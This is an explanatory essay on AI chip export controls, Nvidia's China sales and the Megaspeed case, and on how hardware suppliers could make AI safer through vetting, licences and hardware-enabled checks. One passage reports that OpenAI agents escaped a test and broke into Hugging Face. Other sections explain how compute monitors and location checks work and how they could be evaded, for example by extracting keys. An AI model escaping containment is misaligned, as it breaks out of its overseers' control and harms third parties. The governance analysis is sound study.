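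Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. His argument also depends on what the leading country does with its lead. A lab two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem and stay ahead, which a lab two weeks ahead probably can't do. But if American labs go as fast as possible anyway, keeping China behind does little to prevent an accident in America. Export controls could also make China less willing to join the international slowdown that Amodei called for in September, although they give the United States something to offer in return.

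### What China can make for itself

Huang claims both that China has plenty of chips and that Nvidia's sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology. These claims are compatible if each Nvidia chip replaces Huawei chips with about the same computing power, though critics call them contradictory. Estimates of Chinese chip output show whether such replacement is plausible.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. On paper, each does about 80% as many calculations per second as an H200, so a year's output would equal about 480,000 H200s. Chinese companies had meanwhile ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, Reuters reported that December. If Nvidia had filled those orders and Huawei had sold nothing, Chinese buyers would still have received about four times as much computing power as Huawei planned to supply. Using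 Bloomberg's highest figure for Huawei's output, they would have received about three times as much.

These are plans and orders, not deliveries, and Huang told Patel that Huawei had already shipped millions of chips. But other estimates suggest a large gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Patel put China's computing power at about a tenth of America's. Huawei also depended on a stockpile of Samsung memory that it couldn't legally replenish.

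Given these figures, Huang's point about electricity also weakens his own argument. Cheap power lets a company run more chips, but only if it can get them. If China has empty data centres with the power already connected, as Huang said, it could use every imported chip immediately.

Some chips reach China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with 140,000 as its central guess. Renting chips abroad gave China access to more. This is a serious leak, but much smaller than two million legal sales.

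Patel and Mowshowitz have the stronger argument for the next few years. Huang's case is stronger over ten or twenty years, since Chinese factories will improve and the software habits that developers form now may last. The weight each period deserves depends on what one expects from AI. People who expect it to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, can reasonably worry about losing a market for decades. But there is little reason to strengthen a rival now for the sake of sales in 2040 if one expects the most dangerous systems to arrive before 2030.

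### Surveillance and military use

Chinese police have already used American technology for repression. In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation based on leaked emails, procurement documents and other records. Part of it concerned i2, IBM software that finds connections between people in police data. The AP reported that Landasoft, a Chinese company and former IBM agent, sold i2 to police and later copied it to build its own system. Police in Xinjiang used Landasoft's system to flag people as suspicious during the mass detention of Uyghurs and other minorities. IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police.

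The investigation also covered Nvidia, which as recently as 2022 had publicised Chinese surveillance firms' use of its chips, including to train a system that recognises people by their walk. Nvidia told the AP that those relationships had ended.

Limits on chip speed would have done little to prevent any of this. Police databases run on ordinary servers, and a system that recognises people by their face or gait needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model does. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, Congress restricted exports of police equipment to China, but that law mostly doesn't cover general-purpose computers. A supplier that wants to stay out of such projects has to look at what each customer does, even when it sells slow chips.

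Military buyers can also get by with small orders. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a Georgetown University study, found 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. Huang nevertheless told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reported on purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted. Orders this small are easy to hide among a distributor's other sales. They wouldn't train a frontier model, so they pose a different danger from the one that worries Amodei.

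### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has bought large amounts of Nvidia hardware. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). CBS News also covered the indictment in *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

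Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. He allegedly ordered them through other companies while admitting in text messages that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Some of the servers went to a Chinese conglomerate, unnamed in the indictment, that appears to be Alibaba. Prosecutors say Shao conspired with a co-founder and a former sales manager of Super Micro, an American server maker, in a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of its servers.

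No court has ruled on these claims. The Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October, in an earlier stage of the case. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has refused to deal with Megaspeed since February 2025.

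Huang had told Congress the week before that Megaspeed did not divert chips (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). After 11 hours of private questioning, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia hadn't known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). By the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). Those numbers don't prove wrongdoing, since any careful witness would say the same about things he couldn't remember. But the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). The charge is serious because deliberate ignorance doesn't legally protect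 exporters.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may also have had a conflict of interest. In November, news outlets reported that he had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has said he doesn't believe he gave her sensitive information. The relationship matters because a chief executive can influence which customers get scarce chips and how closely his staff examine those customers. Nobody has shown publicly that Huang did either for Megaspeed. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were about his sales, not his private life, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

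*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls (International Business Times, *Nvidia Under Pressure Over China Chip Sales*, 2026). The company's trade compliance team will report to the committee, according to Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026).

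That same week, the board's chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Trump took credit for the decision (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that senior government officials had given the board input and that Huang posed no national security risk. Trump cited the attorney general as saying that nothing suggested Huang had broken the law (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

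None of these statements settles whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed properly. The board's own investigation continues, and in early December Nvidia delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export violations. The new committee is a sensible reform, because it consists only of independent directors, who can question a sale that the chief executive favours. The government's reassurance is worth less than usual because the president had publicly campaigned for Huang's return, and his administration is due a quarter of the proceeds from any H200 sales to China.

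### How a supplier checks a customer

In a basic check, the supplier compares the buyer's name, address and directors with government lists of barred parties, then considers whether the business is plausible. A company that orders 5,000 servers should have a building to put them in, a contract for electricity and people who can run them. This catches known offenders and careless impostors, but a smuggler can take a few days to register a new company that isn't on any list.

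A buyer's ownership is hard to establish because the supplier has to trace the buyer through any holding companies to whoever controls it and find out who is paying. Even a careful supplier can miss a hidden customer. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after discovering that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had been on an American blacklist since 2019. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

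A supplier can try to prevent resale by forbidding it in the contract, recording serial numbers, and inspecting the site after delivery. When prosecutors first charged the men linked to Super Micro in March, they alleged that the conspirators had set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find while the real ones were in China. Chips that report their own location would make this trick harder. The case also suggests that a chip designer can't leave the checking to the companies that build and sell its servers, because some of the accused worked for such a company.

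Cloud rental needs no smuggling, because the hardware stays where the supplier delivered it and only data crosses the border. The chip supplier has to rely on the data centre to identify its tenants, and a tenant may be renting on behalf of somebody else. The November rule counts the computing power in one data centre or in several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently split its order and rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, or 14,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold. Those chips would be poor for training one large model, because the links between sites would be too slow, but they could run finished models well.

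Checks also hurt honest buyers. Some of the Asian customers that lost their clearance when Nvidia tightened its vetting in 2025 had probably done nothing wrong. Under a fair system, sellers would tell rejected buyers what was missing and let them apply again. They would also focus mostly on large orders, since the profit on 5,000 servers can cover an investigation that would cost more than the profit on ten.

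### Does a seller's duty end with the law?

A chipmaker has good reasons to follow export law and go no further. It lacks a government's spies, diplomats and voters. A firm that runs its own foreign policy could favour its friends or punish a country for commercial reasons. If it refuses a legal sale, a competitor may make the sale instead. Huang can also point out that elected officials approved the H200 sales, so he is not defying anyone by wanting to make them.

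But the law on these sales has changed too often to be a reliable guide to right and wrong. Selling an H20 to a Shanghai data centre without a licence was legal in March 2025 and illegal in May, though the chip and its likely uses were the same. Renting large clusters to Chinese companies achieved much of what the export ban was meant to prevent, yet it was generally lawful until November 2026. A government that takes a share of the revenue from each sale is also no longer judging it on security alone.

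Even a law that changes can settle who should decide. Whether China as a whole should have advanced chips is a question of national strategy, and a company should usually accept its government's answer while arguing openly for a different one if it disagrees. But a supplier may know facts about a particular buyer before any official does, such as that it is a front or is building a system to track a minority. No export licence obliges the supplier to sell, and Nvidia's human rights policy already commits the company, in principle, to restricting business with partners over concerns about abuse without waiting for the government to act.

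A supplier could follow the law on which countries it can sell to and set its own rules for customers. It could turn away buyers that won't name their owners or, for large cloud providers, their main tenants. It could refuse to adapt products for police forces that carry out mass repression, even where the hardware needs no licence. It could also report suspected diversion to the authorities instead of just closing the account. The company would lose some sales, but it wouldn't have to decide which nations deserve AI.

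### Buyers at home and in allied countries

The danger of mass surveillance can come from allies of the United States as well as its rivals. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The following month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, because its terms forbid using them for mass surveillance of civilians. Israel is an American ally, and no export control required Microsoft to act.

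Microsoft reached its decision by examining its own business records, without reading the customer's data. This answers the common objection that a supplier can't check for misuse without spying on its customers. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the project. It was also renting out a service that it could switch off, whereas a company that sells chips outright has to vet the buyer before delivery.

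A buyer's nationality matters even less for the risk of losing control of AI. The agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company that needs no export licence to buy chips for American data centres. A supplier that checks who owns a Singaporean cloud company but never asks an American lab about its safety tests is overlooking this risk.

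Scarcity also raises a question of fairness among these buyers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia sets a price and then fills orders first come, first served. Mowshowitz didn't believe him, because demand had far exceeded supply for years and a strict queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Nvidia doesn't publish the queue. If it disclosed its rules for allocating chips and let an auditor check them, American labs could see whether the ones Nvidia partly owns were getting chips first, and foreign buyers could see whether it had made exceptions for a favoured customer.

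## Can a hardware company make its customers safer?

Some founders have entered the AI hardware business because they hoped to make advanced AI safer. Fathom Radiant, a start-up in Boulder, Colorado, worked on faster links between chips and said it wanted labs to build AI safely, but it gave few public details of how the links would help. A supplier with this aim can put conditions on its sales, favour careful customers or build limits into the hardware. The effect of these measures depends mainly on whether customers can buy from someone else.

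### Fathom Radiant

William and Michael Andregg, who had earlier founded a DNA-sequencing company, started Fathom Computing, which first tried to build a computer that used light. As Feldman reported in *Optical Computing Startup Demos Training of Neural Networks* (2018), they had a prototype that could train several kinds of neural network, and they expected to offer their first systems through the cloud within a couple of years. They wanted to eventually train networks as complex as the human brain.

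Fathom Radiant kept that goal but concentrated on the interconnect. The brain has about 125 trillion synapses, according to the Colorado Photonics Industry Association's directory entry *Fathom Radiant*, and the company wanted to close the gap between that number and the size of existing neural networks. Just storing a model with 125 trillion parameters at eight bits each would take at least 435 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would have to exchange data constantly. Copper wires can carry very fast signals only a few metres, while glass fibre carries them much further and loses less energy.

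Fathom Radiant therefore combined electronic switches with optical links. One of its job advertisements, *RTL Design Engineer*, lists a switch that would move at least 3.2 terabits a second, fast enough to transfer a trillion-parameter model in 2.5 seconds. Another, *Advanced Packaging Engineer*, describes work joining silicon chips to materials such as gallium arsenide, which can emit light.

Built In Colorado's company profile *Fathom Radiant* lists 39 employees and names Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures among the investors. Public funding records are incomplete. BounceWatch's *Fathom Computing* lists a €2 million round in July 2020, and VCBacked's *Fathom Radiant* lists $1.5 million in April 2023. Together, those sums would barely have paid 39 people for a year, so the investors probably put in more.

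Michael Andregg wrote on his forum profile that he had set up Fathom Radiant as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit. The company promised to "make a difference in how safely advanced AI systems are developed and deployed" and to let developers train models far larger than any that existed. In 2022, the forum post *What is Fathom Radiant's theory of change?* discussed both promises. It acknowledged that the hardware would make models more capable, but asked, "how is this supposed to advance AI safety?"

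Fathom Radiant wrote in a February 2024 job advertisement, *Digital Design Engineer (SerDes)*, that it didn't consider "beneficial advancement inevitable" and believed it could affect how and when safe machine intelligence arrived. It also said its charter bound it to help reduce the risks. But any maker of fast interconnects could adopt the same aims, and the advertisement doesn't describe what Fathom Radiant would do differently.

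A defender of the plan could say that the company might have improved safety by selling first to the labs it considered most careful, using its access to engineers and executives to push for better testing, or spending its profits on safety research. But the technology itself only makes larger models practical. The safety benefit would have depended on what the company chose to do once it had customers to please.

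Fathom Radiant isn't known to have supplied any frontier lab, so it apparently never had the chance to make one safer. According to The Org's professional profile *William Andregg*, he led Fathom Radiant's rebranding as Singular Systems, where he has been a co-founder since March 2024. The profile also states that Vicarious AI bought Fathom Computing. Such profiles are weak evidence, and the dates on this one are hard to reconcile. Michael Andregg founded Eon Systems, another public benefit corporation, in 2024, according to The Org's *Michael Andregg*.

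Other companies developed optical links without a safety mission. One was Celestial AI, which the chip company Marvell bought. Its founders told imec, a Belgian research centre, that they had started it because AI systems were spending too much time waiting for data. Nvidia helped fund another, Xscape Photonics, which had raised $81 million in its current round by March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xscape debuts its first laser-based optical interconnect after raising $37M* (2026). If Fathom Radiant had refused to sell to a careless lab, the lab could soon have bought optical links from another company.

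### A licence with safety terms

A later proposal tried to make the safety conditions explicit. A public benefit corporation would acquire the rights to university inventions that could speed up AI, such as a faster way of moving data, and license them only to labs that agreed to prioritize safety. Labs could spend any time an invention saved them on safety work. The corporation would reserve a board seat for a safety expert. The proposal was based on the example of Qualcomm, whose patents most phone makers have to license.

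Qualcomm's history shows that a gatekeeper can impose terms on a whole industry. For years it refused to sell its chips to phone makers that hadn't also licensed its patents. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over this practice in 2017 and won at trial, but Qualcomm won on appeal in 2020. However, much of Qualcomm's power came from patents on technology that every phone needed to connect to a standard mobile network. No such standard requires a lab to use a particular interconnect, and competitors can often design around a patent.

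Patents also give their owners less control over customers than the proposal assumes. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled that once a company sells a patented product, or lets a licensee sell it, the company can no longer use the patent to control what buyers do with it. So if the corporation licensed an invention to a chipmaker, it would have to require the chipmaker to get each lab to sign a separate contract.

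A contract that names an action an outsider could check would be better than a promise to "prioritise safety", which would be nearly impossible to enforce. For example, if the invention cut a training run from 100 days to 80, the lab could agree to give independent testers the finished model for 20 days before release. The lab would still release the model no later than it would have without the invention. But it would lose its head start over any rival that had similar technology and no such contract, so it would have a reason to look for that technology instead.

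### What a supplier can demand

A lab will accept a safety condition only if complying is cheaper than switching suppliers. Roughly,

highest acceptable cost of the terms = lab's gain over its best alternative − extra price charged

Suppose a supplier's interconnect saves a lab $500 million compared with the next best product, but the supplier charges $300 million more than its rival. Its safety terms can then cost the lab at most $200 million before the lab would do better to switch. If each month of delay costs the lab $100 million, the supplier can demand two months of extra testing. If it matched the rival's price, it could demand five. The three additional months would come out of its investors' profits, so a safety mission needs investors who have agreed to accept lower profits. If a rival catches up and the saving falls to $50 million, the supplier can demand only two weeks, even if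 it charges nothing extra.

During a shortage, the supplier has the cheaper option of moving careful labs to the front of the queue. This costs it almost nothing, because somebody will buy every chip anyway. A late delivery could hurt a lab badly. The capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, so a lab that gets its chips three months late would have a cluster about a quarter smaller than that of a rival growing at this pace. But the labs rent most of their computing power, so a lab that Nvidia put at the back of the queue could rent from a cloud company nearer the front, unless Nvidia persuaded its cloud customers to apply the same priorities. Nvidia would also lose this leverage when the shortage ended.

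Refusing to sell is a stronger measure, but a supplier that depends on a customer can't easily threaten to do so. Jensen Huang has agreed in principle to stop supplying an irresponsible developer. But if Nvidia cut off OpenAI, it would lose sales, reduce the value of its shares in the lab and perhaps have to pay some of the lab's rent. OpenAI knows this, but the threat would be more believable if Nvidia published in advance what would trigger a refusal.

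Drug companies have refused sales to stop a legal use of their products. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck learned that American prisons were using its sedative pentobarbital for executions. It began reviewing every order, refused to sell to prisons in states that carried out lethal injections, and made other buyers promise not to resell the drug. More manufacturers adopted similar rules, and in 2016 Pfizer closed the last open-market source of approved execution drugs. States postponed executions and struggled to find supplies. Some eventually turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas.

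The drug companies had little to lose by refusing, because prisons bought few of their drugs and the orders embarrassed them. An AI hardware company would have more to lose, since frontier labs are among the most important customers it can have. The drug companies also knew exactly which use they wanted to prevent, whereas a chip supplier that objects to reckless training would first have to define it. Even so, the case shows that a maker of a general-purpose product can control much of its distribution when it wants to, and that refusals by many suppliers can slow a determined buyer without stopping it.

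### Giving compute away

Donating compute to safety research doesn't require anyone to accept unwelcome terms. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that most of Nvidia's five-year, $250 million pledge to Britain would go to the wider safety community, with a share for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The work covers secure AI agents and the security of openly available models.

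At $3 an hour for an H100, the yearly $50 million would rent about 1,900 of them full time. That is a lot for a university group, but only about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The gift was also less firm than its $250 million valuation implied. Nvidia had set that figure itself, and had yet to choose the cloud providers or agree terms with them. Five days before announcing the gift, Nvidia had promised four times as much to American science.

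Dina also pointed out that the money would pay for access to Nvidia's chips through its cloud partners, and that the researchers would use Nvidia's software for running agents securely. Giving compute is sensible for a chipmaker, since that is what it has. But researchers who rely on a company's hardware may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. Nvidia could reduce that worry by letting an independent body distribute the compute and by committing to all five years at once, so it couldn't withdraw the gift after an unwelcome paper.

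Donated compute doesn't make a customer accept the researchers' findings. If the researchers discover that a common way of containing agents doesn't work, a lab can ignore them unless its supplier or government requires a fix.

### Can competing suppliers act together?

A lab that loses one supplier can turn to another, so several suppliers acting together would have far more influence than one. But competition law makes joint action difficult. Under American law, a company acting alone can usually choose its customers, although a dominant company has less freedom. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer may be an illegal boycott.

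Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In the 1970s an American society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Chipmakers that jointly refused to supply reckless labs could argue they weren't fixing prices, but they would be taking a serious legal risk, especially if the refusal also helped labs they owned shares in.

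Suppliers have some lawful options. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The Defense Production Act, a wartime statute, lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods. Each supplier could also decide separately to require the same public safety audit. The simplest solution is a law that imposes the same condition on every supplier, which would also remove the fear of losing sales to a less careful competitor.

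### Can a charter protect the mission?

Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. This protects directors who refuse a profitable but dangerous order, though it doesn't require them to refuse. Only shareholders can sue if the directors balance these interests badly, and normally only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to remove the public purpose.

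The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why even well-meaning shareholders might abandon a mission. Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 while it insists on safety terms and would be worth $100 if it dropped them. A bidder who plans to drop them offers $90. Each small shareholder gains $10 a share by accepting, and can reasonably assume that one person's decision won't affect the outcome. So they may all sell, even if as a group they would rather keep the safety terms. Hart and Zingales called this tendency "amoral drift". Hardware start-ups are particularly vulnerable to it because larger chip companies often buy them, as Marvell bought Celestial AI.

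Investors can also apply pressure without a takeover. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, its investors could turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure (Ebrahim, 2026). A year later, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit that had controlled it now owns about a quarter of the shares.

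Outside guardians who can overrule investors provide more protection in theory. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter about the only three for-profit companies known to have tried this. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, but the two ended up in court, and one of the founders resigned in 2025, saying that the promised independence was gone. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In both cases the guardians had legal authority but depended on people who could ignore them or quit.

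Anthropic is the third. Its board is elected by stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, according to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*. In its October 2026 filing to go public, the company stated that the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly hold company stock. The stock restriction removes one obvious conflict of interest, but the company can amend the arrangement, which has not yet been tested by a public fight between the trustees and the shareholders.

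Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, has a stronger structure. A foundation has owned it since the nineteenth century, and the foundation's rules forbid selling it, though ASML holds a minority stake in the chip-equipment division. Zeiss's mission is to support science and its employees, and it has no special policy on frontier AI. But its example shows that a critical supplier can survive for generations without outside shareholders in control. A new chip company would find this hard to copy, because it needs a lot of money before it has anything to sell.

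A founder who needs investors could at least give trustees a veto over a few named decisions, such as selling the company or dropping its safety conditions. The trustees would need their own money and lawyers. Safety terms in customer contracts may also outlast the founders, since whoever buys the company normally takes over its existing contracts. But the new owner can leave those terms out of future contracts.

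### Checking where a chip is

Instead of relying on a company's good behaviour, a hardware-enabled mechanism puts part of the safety condition into the chip or server. The simplest version checks a chip's location. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A server at a known location then sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

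maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Signals sent by radio or through the newest hollow fibres travel nearly as fast as light in empty space, so a cautious inspector would assume a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

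An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and leaves a computer in Singapore to answer for it. That computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it must forward the question to Shenzhen, and the round trip over ordinary fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. The trick would work only if the smuggler could extract the key.

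Estimating a chip's location from its reply time is less useful near a border. If a chip replies to a server in Hanoi in 10 milliseconds, it could still be in southern China. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, but indirect routes and equipment delays usually make the calculated area too large. A chip might also not reply at all, because of a fault, a power cut or smuggling, and someone would then have to visit the site.

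### Licences that run out

A usage licence limits how many calculations a chip can do. The chip counts them and checks the total against a digitally signed licence. When it reaches the limit, it slows down or stops until it receives another licence. The count has to survive a loss of power, or the owner could reset it by unplugging the chip. Intel has used a commercial version, selling server processors with features that stayed locked until the customer paid for them.

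An H100 running at 10¹⁵ calculations a second performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations in 30 days. If each licence covered that amount, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use up more than 190,000 licences. The issuer would probably notice an order that large, and could ask for evidence of safety testing before renewing the licences. A buyer could make the order harder to notice by splitting it between many companies, so the issuer would also need to know who owned each chip.

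Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described a related mechanism in 2024 that would restrict which chips can exchange data with each other at high speed. A hospital could buy a fixed group of 64 chips that work together but can't join a larger cluster at full speed. Of all the mechanisms, this one best suits an interconnect company such as Fathom Radiant, which could have built a maximum cluster size into its switches. That would have given the company a clear answer to the question on the forum. But it would also have limited the main thing the company was selling, and better methods of training over slow links would make the limit less effective.

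Nvidia's experience shows how such limits can fail. In 2021 it sold a gaming card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 outside programmers had defeated it on other cards too. A limit on AI training would attract better-funded attackers than the mining limit did.

### Checking a training run

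An inspector may want to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and regular copies of the model. The inspector would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, check that they match the record and repeat a few short stretches of training to confirm that the record is genuine.

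The inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching the developer, the inspector would need these samples:

| Share of chips used for the undeclared run | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

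In a data centre with 100,000 chips, checking about 300 would probably expose a run that had used 1,000 of them. This assumes the inspector knows about every chip and the owner can't tamper with the fingerprints.

Repeating part of a run is difficult. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, so the inspector must allow small differences without leaving room for cheating. Modern training also uses text that the model itself generates, which makes the record longer. Even a perfect match would only show that the developer had described the run honestly, and somebody would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it was dangerous.

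### What exists now

Several of the necessary parts are already on sale. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can prove their identity and report which low-level software they are running. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Start-ups are working on others. Lucid Computing in San Francisco has advertised for engineers to design secure, verifiable computing systems, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

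It is harder to make these features withstand an owner who can physically tamper with the chip. In October 2025, American university researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. They used the stolen keys to undermine the security of Nvidia chips attached to those processors. Other researchers have designed sealed casings that destroy the keys when opened, but nobody has shown that such a casing could resist a government for years. Existing features are probably good enough to catch a careless reseller, but a treaty between rival powers would need much stronger ones.

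New features wouldn't reach chips that customers already own, but if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 16% of it in two years.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would require a way to track advanced AI chips, using site inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

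Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could implement chip tracking, although "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he isn't neutral, but Nvidia's own location software makes his account plausible.

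The act had not become law by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills Congress was considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding three export-control bills to that package. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that criticism of Huang after his testimony helped win support for the package.

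### Kill switches, privacy and abuse

In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in its H20 chip, the company published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone shut it down remotely. Nvidia argued that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit such features. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip let officials decode private calls, but a researcher soon found how to bypass part of its design, and the government abandoned the project.

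A strong objection to a remote kill switch is that anyone who stole the right key could turn off many AI chips at once, including chips that run hospital systems and weather forecasts. A licence that expires could also shut chips down, though more slowly, if its issuer went bankrupt or came under attack and failed to renew it. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which only sends a signed reply and can't stop the chip. Nvidia made a similar distinction when it accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

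Customers also have reasons to worry about location checks. Checking the location of a server in a known data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but the same check on a home computer could reveal where its owner lives, so tracking rules should exclude consumer products. Training checks could expose a lab's methods to competitors or spies, so the inspector would need to work inside the lab's building or on a sealed machine that reports only whether the record matches.

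The greatest risk of abuse comes from whoever issues the licences. A government could withhold them from an ally during a trade dispute, or from a university that had criticised it. A chipmaker could use them to punish customers for buying from a rival. Foreign buyers who feared this would have good reason to choose Huawei, and the mechanism would then cover fewer of the world's chips.

Engineers can limit this power by requiring several signatures for any change to the rules, for example from three of five independent bodies in different countries. They can publish the design so that outsiders can check what information a chip sends. They could also make an expired licence slow only the links between chips, so that a hospital could keep running its model but a lab could no longer train a large new one.

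## Should a founder, engineer or investor take part?

Chip companies need founders, engineers and investors, any of whom can decline to take part, though an engineer or investor is usually easier to replace than a founder. Most published advice is for engineers, and the best known comes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours tells people with expertise in AI hardware that governance work should be "a top contender" for their career. It suggests forecasting AI progress, designing ways to monitor compute and advising policymakers. It thinks jobs at chip designers and cloud companies are useful mainly for the skills, contacts and credentials they provide, and warns that such work could unintentionally speed up AI.

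But it also tells graduates without experience that they would probably learn the most at companies like Nvidia. Someone who follows this advice could spend several years slightly speeding up AI so that they can make it safer later.

The advice has become more cautious in one respect. *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, a graduate student's forum post from 2021, quotes an earlier 80,000 Hours list of reasons to enter the field. One was to help "fulfill the hardware needs for safety-oriented AI labs", which is close to what Fathom Radiant hoped to do. The current list no longer includes that reason.

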